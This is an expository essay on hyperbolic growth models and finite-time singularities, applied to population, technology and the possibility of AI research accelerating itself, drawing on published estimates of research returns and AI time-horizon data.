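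Growth rates provide another test of the equation. Without upkeep, a city of 10 million should grow about twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a city of 100,000 with the same constants, and upkeep would make that ratio larger. But urban economists usually find that a city's growth rate depends little on its size, which is called Gibrat's law. So the measurements support the idea that people in larger cities are more productive, but they don't show that cities grow hyperbolically.

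### Fossils and inventions

Bellina and colleagues tried to explain several of these curves with one theory, in which new things arise by combining existing ones. If there are M elements and any combination can succeed, the number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each new element. Large combinations are harder to realise, so a combination of i elements gets a weight of α^i, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up all combinations gives approximately

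M' = v·(1 + α)^M,

where v sets the time scale. Each new element therefore multiplies the rate of innovation by 1 + α. Writing y for the rate M' and differentiating gives

y' = log(1 + α)·y².

This is the hyperbola for the rate of milestones. Bellina and colleagues estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. Their theory is a possible reason for a hyperbola, but they take the milestone dates as given, so the objection about memory also applies to these estimates.

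They also find that world population and economic output grow hyperbolically, with singularities in 2084 and 2048 respectively. For population, they count only pairs because reproduction involves two people. The resulting formula predicts that today's population will grow by about 120 million people a year. They say this agrees with the actual increase of about 75 million, although the prediction is 60% too high.

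For biodiversity, they cite a 2007 paper by Alexander Markov and Korotayev, *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, rather than fitting data of their own. The Phanerozoic is the roughly 540 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. Fossil counts have a problem similar to selective memory, because younger rocks are generally more plentiful and less damaged than older ones, so a larger share of recent species is likely to turn up. Part of any late rise in diversity may therefore come from better preservation.

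The evidence on technology is mixed. Sandberg cites François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who argued in 1975 that growth in power, speed, manufacturing and typesetting had been faster than exponential and probably hyperbolic. Each technology, they said, followed its own smaller logistic curve. Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, under which first-rate scientific findings grow only with the logarithm of the resources invested, so exponentially rising investment would produce only a linear increase.

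United States patents are the only series that Bellina and colleagues found to be exponential. They rose especially fast until about 1860 and grew exponentially afterwards. Officials recorded them at the time, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's later view of history. A patent count is still a crude measure of technology, because a minor gadget counts as much as the transistor and changes in the law can alter the number of applications.

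Bellina and colleagues explain the difference by treating each patent as a combination of technology codes, the patent office's categories for inventions. The number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes, as the theory predicts. But the number of codes grew only linearly with time until 1980, so patents grew exponentially with time as well. New patents did not speed up the creation of codes, whereas in the milestone model every new combination becomes an ingredient for later ones and speeds up the process. If codes had appeared in proportion to the number of existing patents, the same equations would have led to a singularity.

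## Can a real process follow the curve to its end?

No population, economy or city can become infinite, so none can follow y' = ky² to its singular date. Some economists reject the equation altogether for this reason. Sandberg quotes economists who in 2007 set two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge. The first, which they take from the growth theorist Robert Solow, is that knowledge must never become infinite at a finite date. The second is that, going back in time, knowledge must shrink to zero only in the infinitely distant past.

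They apply these conditions to X' = gX^φ, where X is knowledge. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is below 1, X was exactly zero at a finite date in the past. With φ = 1/2, for example, knowledge is proportional to the square of the time since that date. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

This argument assumes that one equation holds for all time. By that standard, exponential growth of anything that needs resources fails too. Sandberg points out that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a spacefaring civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually exceeds. Knowledge takes up less room, but physics also limits how much information a system can hold, to about 10⁴³ bits for one of 1 kilogram and 1 metre. Economists still use exponentials because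 an equation can describe a few centuries well even if it doesn't hold forever.

Sandberg makes the same case for the hyperbola. Astronomers use Newton's law of gravity to calculate orbits even though it gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance. Likewise, when a growth model becomes infinite at some date, something missing from the model must take over before then. Ord adds that a model may fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of sizes. The 2% hyperbola of the earlier examples, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, grows from 10 to 1,000 in its last five years.

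Johansen and Sornette compare the end of the curve to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster. In the idealised equations it completes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but friction stops a real coin first. They argue that friction and the finite size of the Earth round off the population curve too. World population growth peaked in about 1970, some 80 years before their singular date. They consider this close because 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied.

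The coin is good evidence that a singular equation can describe something real, but it is less convincing as a defence of the forecast. If the forecast still counts as a success when growth slows 80 years early, it is hard to say what would count as a failure. Growth must depart from the curve by the singular date, but we can't tell from that date how much earlier it will do so.

A few quantities can follow the curve to its end. Suppose a machine breaks down 10 times a year, and engineers steadily reduce that number by one each year. The average time between breakdowns is the reciprocal of a number that falls linearly, so it follows y' = ky² exactly. It is a tenth of a year at the start, half a year in year 8 and infinite in year 10, when the machine no longer breaks down. Ord uses this kind of measure to show that an infinite value need not be absurd, which matters when choosing a measure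 of AI capability.

### Limits on size and on the growth rate

A ceiling on size turns the curve into the bounded hyperbola, and the height of the ceiling has little effect on when growth reaches half of it. With 2% initial growth, the bounded hyperbola reaches half of a ceiling of 100 in year 50.8, half of a ceiling of 1,000 in year 50.2, and half of a ceiling of a million within a few hours of the end of year 50. So the singular date can be a good estimate of when growth will run into a distant ceiling, though it doesn't indicate how high the ceiling is.

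As Ord notes, diminishing returns like those in Jones's model slow growth but don't create a ceiling. Growth has a ceiling only if its speed falls to zero at some finite size.

Under y' = ky², the relative growth rate reaches g when 1/g years remain before the singularity. If g is the maximum possible rate, the process leaves the curve at that point and grows exponentially. A human population can grow by at most about 4% a year, so it would leave the curve about 25 years before the singularity. Organisms that can double every 20 minutes, as some bacteria do, would leave it only about half an hour before. If the limit is instead on the absolute increase per year, growth becomes linear once it reaches that limit.

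A limit on reproduction would have ended the hyperbola of world population eventually, but families chose to have fewer children long before it applied.

### Running out of resources

A nonrenewable resource can limit growth, and the number of doublings it allows depends on the growth curve. Suppose each unit of size uses a fixed amount of the resource per year. Exponential growth uses twice as much in each doubling as in the one before, because every doubling takes the same time. Hyperbolic growth uses the same amount in every doubling, because each one starts at twice the size of the last but takes half as long. A stock that lasts for ten doublings of a hyperbola starting at 2% growth per year would last for only about three doublings of a 2% exponential.

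Each doubling uses the same amount of the resource, and the hyperbola doubles infinitely many times before its singular date, so it would exhaust any finite stock first. With an exponent above 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that their total use is finite, and a large enough stock would last to the end. Both results assume that running the system consumes the resource. If the material instead becomes part of the system, as concrete does in a city, the stock limits the system's size whatever the exponent.

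The political scientist Rein Taagepera combined population, technology and resources in a model of 1979, which Sandberg summarises. With P for population, T for technology and R for the remaining resources, one can write the first two equations as

P' = g·(1 − e^(−aT^n))·(1 − P/K)·P, where K = f·T^q·R/(R + C)

T' = h·(P/(U + P))^m·T.

The first bracket makes the relative growth rate rise with technology, towards a maximum of g. The second is the logistic's braking factor, with a ceiling K that rises with technology but falls as resources run low. When R falls to C, the ceiling is half what the same technology could otherwise support. In the equation for technology, extra people speed up progress while P is small compared with U, but make little difference once P is much larger than U.

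A third equation describes how fast people use up resources. The amount each person uses rises with technology until technology reaches a level V, then either levels off or falls as societies learn to recycle.

Early on, population and technology are both small and resources are plentiful. The first two equations then reduce to P' proportional to T^n·P and T' proportional to P^m·T. Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that T^n becomes proportional to P^m, so

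P' is proportional to P^(1+m).

With m = 1 this is y' = ky². What follows depends on which condition fails first.

| What happens first | What population does next |
|---|---|
| Resources run low | Levels off, then probably declines |
| Technology passes V, so people recycle or stop using more per person | Continues hyperbolically until another limit applies |
| Population passes U while resources last | Grows double-exponentially |
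| The growth rate approaches g | Grows exponentially |

Population growth is double-exponential when technology improves at a constant rate h, because the population's growth rate rises with the level of technology. This can't last either, since the growth rate can't exceed g. Growth at a fixed maximum rate is exponential, although Sandberg groups the last case with recycling and describes both as continued hyperbolic growth.

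Population stays finite in Taagepera's model, but it can change abruptly from one kind of growth to another. Depletion is the only case in the table that leads to a decline. *A global model of population-resource interaction* (Badger, 2003) fitted a simpler model of this kind to twentieth-century data. In that model, technology speeds up population growth until declining resources slow it down, and population peaks, falls and then settles slightly above its low point.

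Taagepera later gave more weight to limited space. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, fits a curve with a singular date of 1980 to population estimates from AD 400 to 1900, and argues that earlier researchers got dates after 2000 because they included years in which growth had already begun to fall behind. He then "tames" the curve:

P = A/(log(B + e^((D − t)/τ)))^M

Here D is 1980, M is 0.70 and τ is 22.9 years. Long before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the logarithm is almost exactly (D − t)/τ, and the curve is a hyperbola with p of about 2.4. Long after 1980, the exponential term vanishes and population levels off at A/(log B)^M, or 10.2 billion. Taagepera interprets τ as the time population takes to react to a nearby ceiling, and notes that it is close to the time a child takes to grow up and need a full share of resources.

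The formula has held up well so far. For October 2026 it gives about 8.1 billion people, compared with a real number of about 8.3 billion, and a growth rate of 0.8%, which is also close to the real one. But it puts the peak growth rate at 1.6% in the late 1970s, well below the real peak of 2.1% in the 1960s, which Taagepera attributes to recovery from the Second World War. The formula's success also doesn't show that a shortage of space slowed growth, because falling birth rates would bend the curve in the same way if parents simply wanted smaller families.

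### Growth in discrete steps

Ord argues that feedback takes time. In a differential equation, every gain contributes to further growth immediately, but a child has to grow up and a new machine has to be built before either adds anything. Ord calls the time for one turn of the feedback loop the generation time. His example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, one about every tenth of a second.

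If every generation takes equally long, y' = ky² becomes

y(n+1) = y(n) + k·y(n)²,

where n counts generations. With k = 1 and a start of 1, the sizes are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

Once the size is large, the squared term dominates and each step roughly doubles the number of digits, which is double-exponential growth. There is no singularity, because only finitely many steps occur before any date and each adds a finite amount. With the same constants, the solution of the differential equation becomes infinite after one generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

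This holds for any rule that adds a finite amount, however large, at each step. Adding e^y instead of y² gives a tower of exponentials that gains a level every generation, but the result is still finite. A differential equation with a fixed delay, in which growth depends on the size one generation ago, doesn't produce a singularity either.

The generation time may also change. Ord proves that growth in steps has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

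- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Growth in steps can reach the singularity only if the steps take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. Infinitely many steps then happen before a fixed date and carry the size past every finite value. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, and if the total gain is finite, the size never passes a certain level.

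Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies the size y by 2^y. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the size, the times add up to about 101 years and the gains to infinity, so this process has a singularity even though it grows far less per generation.

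A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to produce a finite-time singularity. In the sequence above, the step from 42 to 1,806 contains more than five doublings, and each later step contains more, so the doubling time tends to zero even though the generation time stays fixed.

### Machines that design faster machines

Computers are the standard example of a loop that could shorten its own generations. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled this possibility four decades ago. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and equivalent machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. His equations are

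c' = Rx

x'/x = Ac.

R stands for spending on machines. The constant A is log(2)/4, so computing power per dollar doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size. When the community has doubled, computing power doubles every two years. Combining the equations gives

c' = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

which approaches y' = ky² as c grows, with k = A/2. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1 and 11.11 years for R = 0.1. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52 and 11.00.) He didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. He did think it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

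That expectation relies on the equations holding almost until the singularity. With R = 0.1, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before it. By then computing power per dollar would have to double every two weeks, which is difficult to imagine if each improvement requires new chips. A tenfold increase is less demanding, but it still requires a doubling every five months.

Ord retells Solomonoff's idea with explicit generations. Machines do all the research, and the first doubling of their speed takes 2 years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to 4 years and the speed grows without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

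The outcome changes if no generation can be shorter than some minimum. The table gives the speed after the last completed doubling.

| Year | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | none | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 | none | 1.07 billion | 256 |

Once generations reach a minimum length, growth becomes exponential, because each generation still doubles the speed but no longer takes less time than the last. If each generation instead added a fixed amount to the speed, growth would become linear, and if each squared the speed, it would become double-exponential. Ord finds it plausible that each generation multiplies the speed by a fixed factor. He expects growth of this kind to accelerate, settle at a fast exponential rate and then level off at a ceiling.

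He also thinks some minimum is very likely. Some of the feedback loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a new way of printing chips, while others take seconds, such as changing the software around a model. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, and would soon stop helping if nothing else changed.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) derives the equation from a different starting point. It assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. When people do the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V exponentially. When computers do it, W' = V. Since V' = VW', this gives V' = V², which is y' = ky² with k = 1. If people and computers both contribute, V' = V + V², the pseudo-hyperbolic equation from earlier sections.

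Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that the singularity still occurs if speed rises only as e^√W, but that V = W gives exponential growth. In a message that Hanson (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney similarly argued that knowledge can't keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and more computers are harder to coordinate.

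As with duplicated inventions in Kremer's model, diminishing returns of this kind may only lower the exponent. For example, if W' = √V and V = e^W, then V' = V^1.5, and speed V still becomes infinite in finite time.

A minimum generation time removes the singularity even if returns don't diminish. Ord reports that Moravec had also considered how much faster each generation of machines must be for a singularity to occur. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first and takes 1/n of the time to design its successor, the total design time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, the design times add up to 1.64 times the first one, so there is a singularity. Both calculations ignore the time needed to build and test the machines, which faster thinking can't shorten indefinitely.

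### How much the steps matter

Stepwise growth can look just like a hyperbola for a long time. The table compares the 2% hyperbola with a version that grows in yearly steps, y(n+1) = y(n) + 0.02·y(n)².

| Year | Hyperbola | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 5 | 4.37 |
| 45 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 49 | 50 | 14 |
| 50 | infinite | 18 |
| 53 | none | 64 |
| 55 | none | 575 |
| 57 | none | 1.04 million |
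| 59 | none | 9.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Someone with only the first 40 years of the stepwise data could fit a hyperbola to them with an error of about 1%. That hyperbola would predict infinite growth at year 52, even though the stepwise process does not become infinite then.

The two curves separate when one generation adds about as much as the existing size. Under y' = ky², that happens roughly one generation before the singular date. With 2% initial growth, the size doubles between five and six times before that point if the steps are yearly, and about nine times if they are monthly. The steps in a fast chemical reaction are so short that the ingredients run out long before the difference matters. With human generations, the difference would matter decades before the singular date. Von Foerster's curve has its singularity in 2026, so with 25-year generations the curves would separate in about 2002.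 By then, growth had already been slowing for more than thirty years.

For a forecast, how far a process lags behind the hyperbola often matters more than whether it ever reaches infinity. The yearly-step curve passes 1,000 in year 56, six years after the hyperbola, and passes 10¹⁸ within another three years. If the ceiling is at 1,000, the two curves reach it only about six years apart. A minimum generation time that also fixes the growth per generation makes a much larger difference. In the example of the self-designing computers, raising the minimum from one month to six reduces the speed in year 6 from about a billion to 256.

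Ord warns against being reassured by the absence of a singularity. If automation simply made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year. His argument is more useful for deciding what to measure. Early growth data can't show whether a curve has a singularity, but people can time a feedback loop directly and ask which parts can't be sped up.

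## Does AI progress follow this curve, or could it?

AI progress has not followed y' = ky² so far. The main measures of AI capability have grown roughly exponentially since 2024, at a faster rate than before. Growth could become hyperbolic if AI systems took over the research that improves them, because every improvement would then add to the research labour. Estimates of this feedback's strength fall on both sides of the threshold for a singularity.

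### The research loop

Most models of the loop start from Jones's equation for ideas. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power, and let L be research labour:

A' = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the speed. The exponent λ is the return to more researchers, which is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so 1 − β equals the φ used in earlier sections.

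As long as people do the research, L does not depend on A. If AI systems do all of it, as Ord explains, labour equals the available computing power C (usually called compute) times software efficiency:

L = C·A

Substituting this gives

A' = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If compute is fixed, this becomes y' = ky^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so a singularity occurs if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases, with λ less than, equal to and greater than β. In all three, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

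| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Year 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Year 2 | 5.4 | 9 | 36 |
| Year 3 | 9.9 | 27 | 3.1 million |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 23% longer | same length | 19% shorter |
| Singular date | none | none | year 3.03 |

Growth proportional to the square of A would require λ to exceed β by exactly 1. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 and β is positive, which keeps the exponent p below 2. So even a successful research loop would probably produce milder hyperbolic growth than y' = ky².

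In this model, AI researchers become more numerous or faster, but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent.

### Estimating the returns to research

Past growth provides an estimate of λ/β. Dividing the first equation by A gives a relative growth rate of δ·L^λ/A^β. If that rate has been steady, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so

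λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of research labour).

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour, and it must be above 1 for a singularity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates it at 1.07 and compares this with earlier figures from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

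| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

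Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. All the estimates are also uncertain because nobody knows how fast efficiency has been rising. Tadepalli pools four measurements. The compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level fell by a factor of 2.7 for language models and 2.5 for image recognition. The fourth measurement includes only the improvements that help small and large models alike, and its factor is just 1.1.

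He estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. λ/β would then be 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 or 0.10, depending on which of the four measurements is used. The estimate also depends on what counts as research input. If the input includes computing power for experiments and grew threefold a year, the pooled estimate falls from 1.07 to 0.84.

The ratio λ/β determines whether there is a singularity, but the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ, because p − 1 = λ(1 − β/λ). With a ratio of 1.07 and λ = 1, p is only about 1.07. Each doubling would then take 96% as long as the one before, and at Tadepalli's present growth rate the singularity would be about 17 years away.

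*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses much stronger feedback in its illustrations. Its values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, come from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues and give p = 1.39. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, it becomes infinite in less than 17 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although most economists expect extra researchers to get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, there would be no singularity.

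### Tasks that AI cannot do

In the equation L = C·A, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. He divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

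A singularity needs sufficient returns on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks, so the supply of AI labour does not grow. The condition for efficiency is the ratio of 1.07 described above.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. With an assumption about how well easy tasks can make up for hard ones, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, where the threshold is again 1.

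METR's tasks may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory, where some projects take months. But the result leaves some room for error. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns stay above 1 as long as each doubling of the horizon automates at least 23% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges. In 49% of 200,000 simulations, both conditions held and a singularity followed. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

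### Is the loop strong enough now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the feedback while people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so the 1% gain raises research productivity by about 0.6%. In the long run, this adds another 0.6% to efficiency.

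The loop strength is therefore about 0.6. It would reach 1 only if each index point raised research productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger. If the loop strength stayed at 0.6, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would without the feedback. But growth would fade if companies stopped adding people and compute.

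The 9% is a rough figure based on how much faster engineers say they work with AI, and such reports vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its own staff using the model Claude Mythos Preview.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that it rises tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, low enough for the loop to exceed it. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and if efficiency had also risen tenfold, the index should have gained about 25 points a year, but it has gained only about 15.

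Several bottlenecks could stop the loop from strengthening. People may still have to choose which ideas to pursue. Experiments also need compute. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so his 49% may be too high. Good training data could also run short.

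AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two steps whose costs add up. If each accounts for half the total cost and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Growth would then accelerate for a while, then stall. AI might likewise become very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much more useful elsewhere in the economy.

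Revenue works in the other direction, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) show that a network of such loops can produce a singularity even if no single loop could. A research loop of strength 0.6 would be enough if the loops that run through revenue added more than 0.4. The revenue loops are slower, though, because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

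Companies could also weaken the loop deliberately. In Li and colleagues' example, diverting a fixed share of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, only delays the singularity, but diverting a growing share can prevent it. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, growth becomes exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

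### What the time horizons show

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time of the leading models' time horizons at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These doubling times shrink as they would on a hyperbola, but the three periods overlap, and the shortest contains the fewest models. Later estimates did not continue the decline. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for horizons at 80% reliability, and *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

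Growth in the horizons sped up. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023. The intervals do not overlap, even though the period since 2019 includes the models from 2023 onward.

The equation y' = ky² does not fit the same data. METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The equation's solution through those two points becomes infinite about two weeks after GPT-5's release.

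A weaker hyperbola passes this test. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the exponent p is about 1.15. The curve through the same two points then has a singularity in the spring of 2028 and reaches a 12-hour horizon 5.6 months after GPT-5. Anthropic gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5. An exponential fitted to GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 12 hours 8.5 months after GPT-5.

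However, an exponential that became steeper in 2024 fits just as well. With a doubling time between 89 days and four months, the horizon would have reached 10 to 15 hours by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The horizons therefore show that growth became faster, but not that it keeps accelerating. They also don't test the research loop with fixed compute. The estimate Tadepalli uses attributes more than half of the growth to additional compute, much of which companies bought with investors' money.

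METR's current tasks are too short to show whether AI progress follows this curve. As Ord notes, the longest take a skilled person 16 hours, and METR does not consider its estimates beyond that length reliable. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the leading models have already reached that limit.

### Why the choice of measure matters

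The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost in a straight line since 2024. Epoch AI (September 2026) put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the pace had nearly doubled around April 2024.

A straight line on this index can reflect exponential growth. In the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, the index works like a logarithm, rising by about 4.5 points whenever effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) doubles. A steady 15 points a year therefore means that effective compute grows tenfold every year. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because the rating is a logarithm of playing strength, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved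 exponentially.

A hyperbola would still bend upwards on a logarithmic scale. Since April 2024 the index has gained roughly 35 points, equivalent to nearly eight doublings of effective compute. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the index would now be rising more than twice as fast as in 2024. Epoch reports no such increase. This is evidence against feedback of that strength so far, although AI did little of the research for most of the period.

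*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the exponent by plotting the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability and taking the slope of the line. The paper claims that the result doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled, as long as better performance always gets a higher number. This can't be right in general. If y' = ky² and someone measures z = y² instead, then z' = 2yy' = 2ky³ = 2kz^1.5, so the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5. If capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, exponential growth gives a slope of 0 instead of 1.

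The date of the singularity depends less on the choice of measure than the exponent does. Ord points out that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date. The same is true of any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. It is not true if one of them has a maximum.

Time horizons are an example. If an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, its 50% horizon is 0.693 divided by the hourly failure rate. A failure rate of 4% gives a horizon of 17 hours, 2% gives 35 hours and 1% gives 69 hours. The horizon becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero, as the time between a machine's breakdowns would, which just means that the system completes every task of this kind.

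Ord adds that such a system could still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, like creativity or learning on the job. It also might not work any faster, so an infinite time horizon would not by itself drive the research loop.

### Forecasts with shrinking doubling times

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that time horizons may grow superexponentially. One argument is that if AI systems ever become reliable at tasks of any length, their time horizon will by definition be infinite, whereas an exponential stays finite at every date. Each doubling of task length may also require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning to plan.

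The group also expects AI to become better than the best people at choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by this kind of judgement, so his estimates aren't evidence against one.

The table shows how much the assumption matters. Both curves start with a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time. In the second, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

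| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 hours | 167 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 6,600 hours |
| 36 | 8,192 hours | 61 million hours |
| 40 | 16,384 hours | infinite |

After one year, the two curves differ by only 30%, and both are already far above the length of the tasks METR can use. The first curve reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after 28 months and the second after 21, so the choice of curve changes the forecast for that milestone by only seven months. Beyond it, the curves diverge sharply.

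The main objection is that the assumed shrinkage largely determines the result. In the second curve, the singularity comes 40 months after the start whether the horizon is now 16 hours or 16 seconds, because the date depends only on the current doubling time and the 10% shrinkage. With 5% shrinkage it would come after 80 months, and with 15%, after 27. The data so far can't distinguish between these values.

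The argument from infinite horizons is also weaker than it looks. It shows that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if AI becomes fully reliable, but not when. The horizon could keep doubling every four months for years and speed up only at the end.

### Random dates and late detection

A fitted curve gives a single date for the singularity, even if progress depends on discoveries whose timing is unpredictable. Li and colleagues replace the smooth equation with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and improvements arrive more often as capability rises. A singularity still occurs only if λ is greater than β, but the model gives a range of possible dates for it.

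The table uses their illustrative values, with p = 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The solution to the smooth equation would become infinite after 16.65 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average singular date, months | 90% range, months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
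| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The date of the singularity can vary by years if progress comes from a few breakthroughs, but lucky and unlucky delays mostly cancel out if it consists of many small steps. If each improvement is a doubling, the typical error in the forecast stays at 37% of the average time remaining as the singularity approaches, even if all the constants are known.

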